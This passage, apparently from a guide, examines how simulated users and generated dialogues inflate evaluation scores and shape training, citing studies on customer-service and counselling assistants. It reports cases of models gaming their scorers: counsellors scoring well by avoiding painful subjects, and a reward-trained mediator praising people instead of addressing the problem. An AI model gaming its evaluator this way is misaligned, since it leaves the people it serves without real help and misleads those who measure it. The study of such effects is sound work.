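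The scene continues until Friday because a closed door alone wouldn't show whether he paid. To write this scene, the generator has to let Karim leave a message unanswered, and the controller has to count his silence as a turn. But if all 30 silent endings in the plan used a shut door and an unanswered text, the set would only replace one formula with another.

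## Using generated dialogues to evaluate models

Suppose a company is testing an assistant that helps flatmates settle arguments about money, and a language model plays Karim. A real Karim wouldn't mention his lost shifts unless the assistant asked. He would lose patience if it got the arrears wrong, and he would reject a repayment plan he couldn't afford. Say the assistant asks the right question 60% of the time, recovers from its mistake 70% of the time and finds a workable plan 50% of the time. If these outcomes are independent, it does all three in 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21% of cases.

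If the simulated Karim mentions the lost shifts without being asked, that rises to 35%. If he also overlooks the mistake, it rises to 50%. If he also accepts any plan, it reaches 100%, and the test no longer measures any of the three skills.

Whether forgiveness raises the score depends on what the company measures. A Ruth who accepts "bit by bit" counts as a success if the company counts satisfied flatmates. But she may lower the score if it checks whether the rent arrives in July, because a more demanding Ruth would have made the assistant improve the plan.

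### Customers who make the task easier

The best evidence of inflated scores comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. GPT-5.2 was always the agent, and a program checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

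In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode, said "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent found the wrong booking in another task, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking but still told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

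These examples fit the idea that forgiving customers make the agent's job easier. But the study didn't change one behaviour at a time, so it can't show how much of the gap of up to 14 points came from tolerance and how much from volunteering information. It also counted angry or accusing words in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent.

The agent succeeded less often with each of the four simulators trained specifically to imitate people than it did with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following the task instructions. A simulator can therefore make a test harder just by failing to follow its instructions, and one that matched the human rate of 63.6% might do so for the wrong reasons.

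Making the simulated customer more difficult didn't solve the problem. In a trial with 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini played the customer with instructions to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the agent's success rates matched its success rates with people less closely than before.

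More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers either. On the study's 100-point index of similarity to people, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

The success rates depend on the database check, whose results often differed from the participants' judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The 63.6% is therefore not the share of customers who got what they wanted.

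### Which people the simulator resembles

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, while people used them in 19.9%.

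The researchers sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%. They then measured how far the simulated success rates were from the human ones. If h is the success rate with people at a given level, s is the rate with simulated customers and w is the level's share of the human conversations, the calibration error is

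Σ w × |h − s|, summed over the six levels.

The tasks were chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants, the average was close to that, at 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

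Some of the error at the hardest level probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would then count as having a 0% success rate. People would appear to do better on such tasks even if they behaved exactly like the simulator. Using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another for the comparison would avoid this. The gap at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, though it depends on only three tasks.

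The simulator also represented some groups better than others:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans who speak Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Indians aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenyans aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigerians aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

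The gap in success between the two American groups was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant.

Politeness can't explain the gap between American speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Standard American English (SAE), because both groups used polite expressions in about 19% of their turns. Telling the simulator to use these expressions sparingly lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for SAE speakers. A blunter simulated customer may therefore match some customers better and others worse.

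Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones to decide who was at fault. They blamed only the agent in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, and only the customer in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of the human ones. The agent therefore succeeded less often with people partly because they misunderstood or left out part of the task. Someone returning their own air purifier might make fewer such mistakes than someone following written instructions, so even the human figures may not match real customer service.

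### Counsellors with cooperative and resistant clients

Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated therapy clients often become compliant after a few turns, which lets an AI counsellor score well through superficial empathy. They varied how much the clients resisted and tested 19 counsellors: four general-purpose models, eleven built for counselling and four versions of their own system, STREAMS.

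Each counsellor met cooperative clients, modelled on the older simulator Patient-ψ, and resistant clients with 30 different profiles. A resistant client becomes defensive when the counsellor touches on a painful belief and seems to confirm it. DeepSeek-v3.2 played all the clients and also scored the sessions, partly using the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which measures a therapist's skill.

Qin and colleagues added a measure of how much the counsellor's next move depends on what the client has just done. If p is a client behaviour, such as denial, and c is the counsellor's next move, such as asking for clarification, the link between them is

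pmi(p; c) = log₂ [probability of c after p / overall probability of c].

A counsellor who asks for clarification in 20% of turns overall but in 80% of turns after a denial gets log₂ 4 = 2 for that pair. The final score is a weighted average over the session,

Σ w × pmi(p; c) / Σ w, where w = −log₂ (probability of p).

A behaviour that makes up half of the client's turns has a weight of 1, and one that makes up an eighth has a weight of 3, so the counsellor's reactions to less common behaviour count for more. But any consistent reaction raises the score, so a counsellor who changed the subject after every denial could also score well.

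The table shows seven of the counsellors. The study reports their skill scores with resistant clients and the gaps between the two settings. The cooperative scores below are calculated from these figures, assuming that a positive gap means a higher score with cooperative clients, as the study's discussion implies.

| | Skill, cooperative | Skill, resistant | Responsiveness, cooperative | Responsiveness, resistant |
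|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAMS-RG | 9.75 | 8.94 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| STREAMS-SFT | 9.39 | 7.37 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.52 | 9.33 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 7.62 | 8.60 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 7.13 | 8.33 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Soulchat2 | 7.06 | 5.39 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| CAMEL | 6.20 | 4.70 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Fourteen of the 15 specialised counsellors scored higher for skill with cooperative clients, but all four general-purpose models scored higher with resistant ones. When clients were resistant instead of cooperative, GPT-5.4 rose from fifth to first of the 19 counsellors for skill, while STREAMS-SFT fell from second to eighth. For responsiveness, GPT-5.4 rose from eleventh to first and Gemini fell from third to seventeenth.

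Qin and colleagues argue that the general-purpose models earned their high skill scores by avoiding the difficult subjects. With resistant clients, these models mostly explained psychology or asked for information and rarely addressed the resistance. That may be right, but the human ratings can't confirm it, because the four licensed therapists rated sessions by only six of the counsellors, none of them general-purpose. STREAMS-RG came first among those six in both the therapists' ratings and DeepSeek's skill scores.

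Clients in the "resistant" setting also didn't resist every counsellor equally. They resisted MeChat, one of the specialised counsellors, in 67% of their turns and Gemini in only 8%, less than the 11% for Gemini's cooperative clients. Gemini may have been unusually tactful, or it may never have raised anything painful. Either way, we can learn little from its scores about how it handles a client who is resisting.

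### Two evaluations built on conflict

Customers and therapy clients usually want something from the other party. Two other studies use generated conflict directly. One tests how models understand conflict, and the other tests whether they can calm it.

*Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaConflicts, a collection of 5,772 dialogues between friends, relatives and romantic partners, created with GPT-4. Some are quarrels and others are ordinary conversations for comparison. For the quarrels, the prompt listed five kinds of hurtful remark, such as moral judgments, unfavourable comparisons and demands, and GPT-4 chose where to use them. GPT-4 also wrote two backstories for each dialogue, one that makes a chosen character look better and one that makes the same character look worse.

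People rated 120 of the dialogues, each shown with one of two backstories. When the backstory reflected badly on a character, raters were less sympathetic towards that character and more likely to consider the same words a problem. For example, Ruth's first complaint about the rent would sound worse if she had borrowed Karim's savings the year before and never repaid them.

The three models tested didn't use the backstories the way people did. When Llama 4 Maverick rated how problematic each turn was, its score for matching the human ratings fell from 52.8 to 37.4 out of 100 after it received a bad backstory. Gemini 1.5 Pro also got worse, while GPT-4o improved slightly. With good backstories, all three overestimated how much better a remark would make the listener feel. A model with that bias might rate Karim's apology as successful when a person wouldn't.

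PersonaConflicts can support this kind of test because people supplied the answers, although they agreed only moderately with each other. It can't show how real quarrels end, or how often real partners say hurtful things, since the prompt asked for hurtful things. People rated the dialogues and backstories believable 87.8% of the time, but a believable quarrel may still be untypical. One participant objected to what sounds a lot like easy reconciliation after a heated exchange, saying "I don't think the last response from Gwen would be realistic" unless she was being sarcastic.

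*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested a prompt based on nonviolent communication, a method that emphasises feelings and needs over blame. In 500 invented scenarios, a simulated user complained to an assistant about someone else, such as an employee who had missed a deadline. After five turns, DeepSeek-V3 scored the change in the user's mood on a scale from −2 (much more hostile) to +2 (much calmer).

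The study describes its simulated users as having low, medium or high resistance, but they are three different models with the same instructions. The table shows each assistant's average score with an ordinary prompt and then with the new one:

| Assistant | Qwen2.5-1.5B as user ("low") | Qwen3-4B as user ("medium") | Llama 3.1 8B as user ("high") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02, then 1.11 | 0.50, then 0.66 | −0.53, then −0.35 |
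| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.05, then 1.23 | 0.20, then 0.39 | −0.69, then −0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.19, then 1.35 | 0.75, then 0.86 | −1.15, then −0.93 |

The new prompt helped in all nine pairings, and using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge gave the same result. This is decent evidence that the prompt changes how these simulated users behave, but not that it calms angry people, because no real users took part.

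In the study's own example of a large improvement, the assistant advises a furious manager on how to approach the conversation "in a non-confrontational way", and the manager answers that he'll try to approach it in a non-confrontational way. Sabour and colleagues list repeating the other party's language as a warning sign in simulated therapy clients, yet here it counts towards the assistant's success.

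The choice of simulated user also reversed the order of the assistants. With an ordinary prompt, Mistral did best with the first two users and worst with the third. The second judge also ranked Mistral last with the third user, but rated the three assistants almost equally with the first. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because with the third user the Llama assistant was talking to a copy of itself.

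### An inflated level and a changed ranking

A company that wants to know whether its assistant is good enough to release needs an accurate success rate. One that is choosing between two assistants needs only the right order, which can survive even if every score is too high. Suppose assistants A and B have these success rates:

| | Easy-going partners | Resistant partners |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 55% |
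| B | 95% | 25% |

If 90% of the simulated partners are easy-going, model A succeeds 82% of the time and model B 88%. If only half of real partners are easy-going, A succeeds with 70% of people and B with 60%. The simulation then overstates both success rates and ranks the models in the wrong order. B does better than A whenever more than 75% of partners are easy-going.

If B's rates had been 75% and 45% instead, it would have been ten points behind A with any mix of partners, so the simulation would have ranked them correctly while still overstating both. A simulation can rank assistants wrongly when they differ in how well they handle resistance, as the counsellors did. For the same reason, testing on the simulated parents who responded so well to sales pitches would favour a sales agent that relies on pitching.

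Large differences between models are safer to trust than small ones. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared 25 versions of customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. An LLM judge's ranking of the agents correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from the automatic success check. But when two agents' success rates were within ten points of each other, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps. All the customers were simulated, so the study tests the judge and doesn't show that the agents would rank the same way with human customers.

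Three people rated how satisfying 150 of the conversations were. The customer's task had failed in 57.5% of those they found satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%), so the ratings were of little use for judging whether the task had succeeded.

A check of the simulator can also miss a fault that changes the ranking. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhou) planted ten faults in simulated users, then applied four existing sets of quality measures. None of the four sets detected the fault of excusing a favoured agent's errors, which changed the agents' ranks. Three sets each detected five or six of the ten faults, and the set adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. Some overall scores favoured simulated users told to approve broken work.

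The researchers' measures caught all ten faults, but they had chosen the faults themselves. When they compared six simulators, the one that best reproduced the reference ranking of agents wasn't the one that behaved most like real users, so a simulator can be useful for choosing an agent without being the most lifelike.

### When a simulator is still useful

Simulated partners are cheap, don't tire and can be rerun, so they are good for finding obvious failures. If an assistant forgets the amount of the debt even when the simulated Karim is very helpful, that should be fixed before testing it with a more difficult Karim. Simulated partners can also be used to compare assistants that differ widely in quality, provided the ranking stays the same with different simulators. They are much less suitable for choosing between assistants of similar quality or predicting a success rate with people.

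A reasonable routine has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that doesn't depend on the partner's approval, such as whether the plan names an amount Karim can pay.
2. Run every assistant with several simulators, including some that resist.
3. Report the results separately for each level of resistance.
4. Have people repeat a subset of the tasks, and check whether the ranking holds.

In the second step, the simulators should come from different developers. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, changing only the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. Agreement between simulators is reassuring but not conclusive, because they may all be too polite in the same way.

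The resistance should also depend on what the assistant does. *Generating conflicts that do not resolve too early* describes ways to build such partners. Telling a simulator how to end the conversation removes this dependence. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), simulated users told to end up frustrated did so in about 75% to 78% of conversations with every agent, roughly six times the human rate. The test could no longer distinguish a good agent from a bad one. To avoid this, the simulated user can start with little patience and lose it as the agent makes mistakes.

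For the third step, the report should include both how resistant the partners were supposed to be and how often they actually resisted each assistant. Otherwise, Gemini's 8% and MeChat's 67% would be listed under the same intended level of resistance.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that the human subset cover every type of task and include both easy and hard ones. Its size depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between success rates of 65% and 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 330 human conversations with each assistant. Detecting the gap between A and B with resistant partners, 55% against 25%, takes only about 40 with each. A small budget is therefore best spent on conversations with people who have a reason to say no.

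## Using generated dialogues as training data

Testing an assistant on an easy-going Karim inflates its score without changing the assistant, but training it on the same dialogues can change how it behaves. Developers train on generated conversations in two main ways. In fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce finished dialogues. In reinforcement learning, it talks to a simulated partner, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

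### What a model could learn from easy forgiveness

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each turn in the data, given the turns before it. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 scenes like the first one between Ruth and Karim. Anyone accused of something apologises in their first reply and is then forgiven, so the model learns to apologise early and to follow an apology with forgiveness. Each scene also stops soon after someone proposes a plan, so the model learns to propose one and end the scene by about the sixth turn, even if the other person is still angry. Because no scene includes an answer like Ruth's "You said that in May," the model gets no examples of how to respond to one.

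In reinforcement learning, the model can try replies that appear in no dialogue, so it could discover a better apology. But it will only learn to prefer that apology if it scores higher than a worse one. A common method has the model attempt the same conversation several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group.

Say the model makes eight attempts and gets 1 point whenever Ruth forgives it. If she forgives all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt named a repayment date and another blamed the boiler. When Ruth forgives with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts get the same reward is

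p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

Less than 1% of the training is wasted if the partner forgives half the time, but 66% is wasted if she forgives either 95% or 5% of the time. A partner who is too stubborn therefore wastes as much training as one who forgives too easily. An easy partner does more harm if the reward also favours short conversations, because the quickest apology then earns the highest reward.

### Assistants trained with simulated users

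The best direct evidence comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user. Everything else stayed the same, including the two language models that scored the conversations. All the simulators in the main comparison started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

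The researchers then tested the copies on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant has to write the last reply. Judge models checked each reply against a list of requirements for that conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Model told to play a user with a given goal | 55.4% | 53.6% |
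| The same, but starting from a real user's first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with a random trait, such as impatience | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

In a separate study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants. In each of at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side and chose the better one. They chose the assistant trained with the plainest role-player over the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the original 58.1% of the time, and over the assistant trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

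The assistant trained with a role-playing model as its simulated user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with the same role-player. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. Using a larger model as the role-player did not reliably improve WildBench scores, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

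So the choice of simulated user can determine whether training helps real people. The study doesn't show that agreeableness was the problem, because the fine-tuned simulator also withheld information and expressed itself less clearly. Participants also never tried the assistant trained with random traits, which was the best of the role-play versions on WildBench. And someone who wants help with a blog post has no conflict to resolve. The gap between the plainest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing (12.9 points) and not significant in maths or coding. Mediating between flatmates is probably more like creative writing than like maths or coding.

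Other studies support the same conclusion but tested their models only on simulated users. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a user simulator on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request. Agents that trained with it averaged 29.5 points across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5. They also did better with each of nine simulated users that neither group had trained with.

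Changing the simulator doesn't always have a lasting effect, though. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared retail-service agents trained with a smaller or larger simulator. Each agent did better with its own simulator after four rounds of training, but not after eight. The differences were within the noise, and each agent was trained only once.

The main evidence against simply making simulated people tougher comes from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; not the Wang who simulated couples). The researchers trained a small model to support simulated people in distress, using each person's final mood as the reward. After training, the model offered more praise and empathy, and its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

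When the researchers trained the model with a more reserved simulator, which accepted 33% of its approaches instead of 52%, the score reached only 66.4. The model did worse even on a harder test with reserved users (44.7 against 59.6). Wang and colleagues suggest that the reserved simulator gave the model too little feedback to learn from. But the test users were also simulated, by default with the same language model as in training, so the scores may partly reflect skill at pleasing that model. A mediator rewarded only for Karim's mood might learn to praise his honesty and never ask about July.

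*UserRL* (2025) trained models with simulated users, then tested them with both simulated users and five doctoral students. The models tended to do better with the students, but the students sometimes gave hints, so this result shows little about how the models would do with less helpful people.

### Models trained on finished counselling sessions

Fine-tuning on generated dialogues is common in counselling research, where privacy makes real transcripts scarce. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared ten collections of support conversations. In the one collection of real chats, between people in distress and trained volunteers, 95.2% of the conversations began with negative feelings and 67.3% ended with positive ones. The share with positive endings ranged from 7.2% to 88.2% among the synthetic collections, so some had more positive endings than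 the real chats and others had far fewer.

All the synthetic collections had a different fault in common, which was that the supporter's replies were less closely connected to what the person felt next. Gong and colleagues measured this with conditional mutual information, written

I(X; Y′ | Y),

where X is the supporter's strategy or emotion, Y the person's current level of distress and Y′ the level in their next turn. The result, in bits, is how much X helps to predict Y′ for someone who already knows Y. It is zero if X doesn't help at all. The researchers also corrected for the stage of the conversation, because two speakers who both follow a schedule can appear to respond to each other.

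The link with the supporter's strategy, such as asking a question or making a suggestion, was 0.039 bits in real chats and 0.007 in a set of dialogues by GPT-4o. Even the human figure is small, since predicting a coin toss perfectly would be worth 1 bit. Still, the link with strategy was weaker than in real chats in six of the eight synthetic collections, and the link with the supporter's emotion was weaker in all eight. Gong and colleagues argue that a model trained on such dialogues may learn when recovery usually happens without learning which replies help bring it about, but they didn't train a model to test this.

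*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) found that four synthetic collections averaged between 6 and 18 exchanges per session, compared with about 36 to 38 in collections with human counsellors. The synthetic clients usually explained a great deal at the start, gave few short answers, and expressed more positive emotion. In one collection, 67.4% of the counsellor's turns ended in a question mark. A model trained on these dialogues could easily learn to rely on clients explaining everything at the start and to answer them with questions.

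Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EmoTrace*, also argue that compliant clients in training data leave models unable to help people whose emotions are unstable. Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *ODRA*, come closest to testing this. They generated therapy sessions with and without a mechanism that made patients resist, then fine-tuned a Llama model on each set. When tested with resistant simulated patients, the model trained on the sessions with resistance scored higher on all six counselling skills, but only by 0.06 to 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o gave the scores, so it is hard to say whether a patient would notice the difference.

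Generated dialogues can also be useful training data. In *SocialSim*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a support chatbot on a large collection of synthetic dialogues, and the chatbot outperformed earlier systems in both automatic and human evaluations. Qi and Inaba expanded short synthetic sessions by following patterns from human role-plays, and a model trained on the longer versions beat other public Chinese counselling models in their tests.

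*The Digital Mirror* describes a randomised trial in which Heinz and colleagues tested the chatbot Therabot with 210 people who had conditions such as depression and anxiety. Therabot's developers used transcripts of therapy sessions curated by experts, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. No one seems to have run a comparable trial of a counselling model trained mainly on dialogues that another model wrote.

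### How a quality filter can make the set worse

Developers often have an LLM judge score the dialogues they generate, then train only on those that score highest. Whether this improves the training data depends on which qualities raise a dialogue's score.

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, show how badly such scores can miss a quality that matters in stories. They measured narrative tension by how hard the ending is to predict. Their measure, 100-Endings, has four steps:

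1. Stop the story after a sentence, beginning about a tenth of the way through.
2. Have a language model write 100 possible endings from the text so far.
3. Have a second model compare each one with what really happens, and count the endings that don't match.
4. Repeat this after later sentences, and average the results.

The no-rate is the share of endings that don't match. Suppose Ruth and Karim's original scene is stopped after "You're right, and I'm so sorry." If they make up and agree on a plan in 96 of the 100 predicted endings, the no-rate at that point is 0.04.

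The researchers compared professional stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by ten leading models. They also looked at scores from EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing test in which Claude Sonnet 4 rates stories on 22 criteria, none of which measures tension directly.

| | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* stories | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
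| Amateur stories, curated | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| Amateur stories, uncurated | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Stories by ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The models' stories had the least tension of any group and the highest scores from the judge. An unpredictable story isn't necessarily a good one, since an ending chosen at random would also be hard to guess. Five expert readers rated the tension of six generated stories, and their ratings correlated with the no-rate at 0.66, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

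The judge also didn't penalise tension itself. When Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan what to reveal and withhold before writing, the no-rate rose from 0.606 to 0.749, while the EQ-Bench score didn't change significantly (82.0 to 85.0). Filtering one model's stories by this score might therefore leave their tension about the same. Filtering is riskier for a set that mixes human and generated stories, because it would tend to remove the human ones.

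In the therapy sessions in *ODRA*, GPT-4o rated the therapist's strategy 5.36 out of 6 when patients didn't resist and 4.09 when they could. The rating for focus fell from 5.50 to 4.20. The lower scores may be fair, because resistant patients are harder to treat, but a filter that kept only sessions scoring above 5 would discard many of the difficult sessions that the model needs in its training data.

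Three psychologists ranked the sessions with resistance far ahead of those from an older system, CACTUS, with average ranks for therapeutic skill of 1.07 and 2.83 out of three. This difference was largely absent from the scores of the judge, GPT-4o, which had given the two systems 4.09 and 4.20 for strategy.

A small preference in the filter could grow if developers train on the surviving dialogues, generate new ones with the resulting model and filter again. Suppose 80% of the dialogues end in reconciliation, and the filter keeps 60% of those but only 30% of the rest. The odds of reconciliation are 4 to 1 at first, and each round of filtering doubles them:

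odds after n rounds = 4 × 2ⁿ.

Reconciliations make up 89% of the set after one round, 94% after two and 97% after three, if each new model reproduces its training set exactly and nobody adds human dialogues.

No one seems to have shown this whole cycle in dialogue, though its separate parts are plausible. Judges can give resistant dialogues lower scores, and models do learn from what remains after filtering, but *ODRA* didn't filter its sessions and *Spoiler Alert* didn't train a model on the stories. Human ratings could cause the same problem. Qi and Inaba learned their patterns from 1,006 of 6,589 role-plays, chosen partly because the person playing the client had given the session a high score. Sessions that ended in frustration may have been less likely to be chosen.

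### Ideal assistants and ordinary people

A developer may have good reasons to want a model that apologises quickly and stays calm. An assistant that has charged a customer twice should probably admit the mistake in its first reply. If it is mediating between the flatmates Ruth and Karim, it should stay calm when they get angry. Idealised turns can therefore be right for the assistant even when they are wrong for the flatmates in the same dialogue.

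One solution is to train on the assistant's turns only. The quantity that training tries to reduce is then

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(turn t, given all earlier turns),

where mₜ is 1 for the assistant's turns and 0 for everyone else's. The model still reads what Ruth and Karim say, but it doesn't learn to say it. Phan and colleagues left the users' messages out of the loss in this way when they trained their agents. Suh and colleagues did the reverse for their best simulator, which learned only the user's side.

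Excluding the human turns from the loss keeps the assistant from learning to talk like Karim, but it may still learn to talk only to people like him. If the human answers every suggestion in the data with "I'd love that", the assistant's next turn will be some form of "Wonderful", and the data will contain no examples of a good reply to "No". Excluding the human turns helps even less in reinforcement learning, because the partner's reactions usually determine which of the assistant's turns are rewarded.

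Mixing real and generated turns also causes problems. PsyDial, one of the collections that Gong and colleagues examined, keeps the words of real counsellors but has a language model rewrite the clients' turns to protect their privacy. The counsellors' replies therefore respond to what the original clients said, rather than to the rewritten turns. Qi and Inaba found that these rewritten clients behaved much like fully synthetic ones.

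A developer could instead keep the real human turns and write an ideal reply to the latest one. Ruth would then be as angry as a real person was, and the assistant could still be calm. But the real person's next message answered a different reply, so each example has to end with the ideal one. The assistant can learn from these examples how to respond to a refusal, but not how to recover when its response makes things worse. Training on whole human conversations avoids the mismatch but can introduce other faults, such as the excessive repetition in GPT-4.1's meetings.

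### An audit of 1,000 dialogues

Before training on a set of generated dialogues, a developer can check whether the endings depend on what went wrong. In this example, people have sorted 1,000 dialogues between flatmates by how serious the wrong was and how the dialogue ended. All the figures, including the human rates, are invented.

| Wrong | Full reconciliation | Partial agreement | No agreement |
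|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: forgot a standing order | 450 | 35 | 15 |
| *Human rate* | *60%* | *25%* | *15%* |
| Moderate: four months of unpaid rent | 300 | 35 | 15 |
| *Human rate* | *30%* | *40%* | *30%* |
| Serious: gambled the rent and lied about it | 120 | 18 | 12 |
| *Human rate* | *10%* | *30%* | *60%* |

In the generated set, 90% of minor wrongs and 80% of serious ones end in full reconciliation. Among people, the rates are 60% and 10%. The generated set therefore has too many reconciliations and, more importantly, whether the characters reconcile hardly depends on what Karim did.

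The simplest repair is to discard dialogues until the endings match the human rates. The scarcest ending in each group limits how many dialogues the developer can keep. The 15 minor quarrels without agreement have to make up 15% of their group, so the developer can keep 100 minor quarrels. The same calculation leaves 50 moderate quarrels and 20 serious ones. Only 170 of the 1,000 dialogues remain, and only two of them show someone forgiving a serious wrong. If the developer also preserves the original balance between minor, moderate and serious wrongs, the total falls to about 130.

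The developer could keep all 1,000 and have the model see the rarer ones more often. Matching the human rates would then require 270 appearances by quarrels without agreement, but the set has only 42 of them, so each would appear more than six times on average. If 25 of the 42 end with a shut door, the model will see a door shut about 160 times. Survey researchers estimate the cost of such weighting with the effective sample size,

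(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each dialogue. Here it is about 318, so the weighted set is worth roughly a third of its apparent size.

Writing new dialogues is better if the budget allows. The developer would replace 450 of the full reconciliations with 222 partial agreements and 228 quarrels that end without agreement. Running the same generator for longer may not provide enough variety, because Gong and colleagues found that several synthetic collections followed the same few emotional paths. The characters in the new dialogues therefore need different private circumstances, not just different names and rents.

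The target will be uncertain. A human rate of 60% based on 50 real quarrels could be 14 percentage points too high or too low, so it would make little sense to delete good dialogues to match it exactly.

Even if generated dialogues matched real ones in how they end, the speakers might get there differently. Gong and colleagues tried prompts that described the missing qualities in detail. With these prompts, the share of GPT-4o's dialogues with positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, closer to the 67.3% in real chats. But the link between the supporter's strategy and the person's next feelings rose only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, still a third of the figure for real chats. The earlier check on how Ruth answers good and bad offers is therefore still needed after resampling.

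A developer training a mediator might also want more refusals than real people produce, just as flight simulators have more engine failures than real flights. The results from *RLVER* suggest introducing the refusals gradually, starting with partners whom the mediator can sometimes win over.
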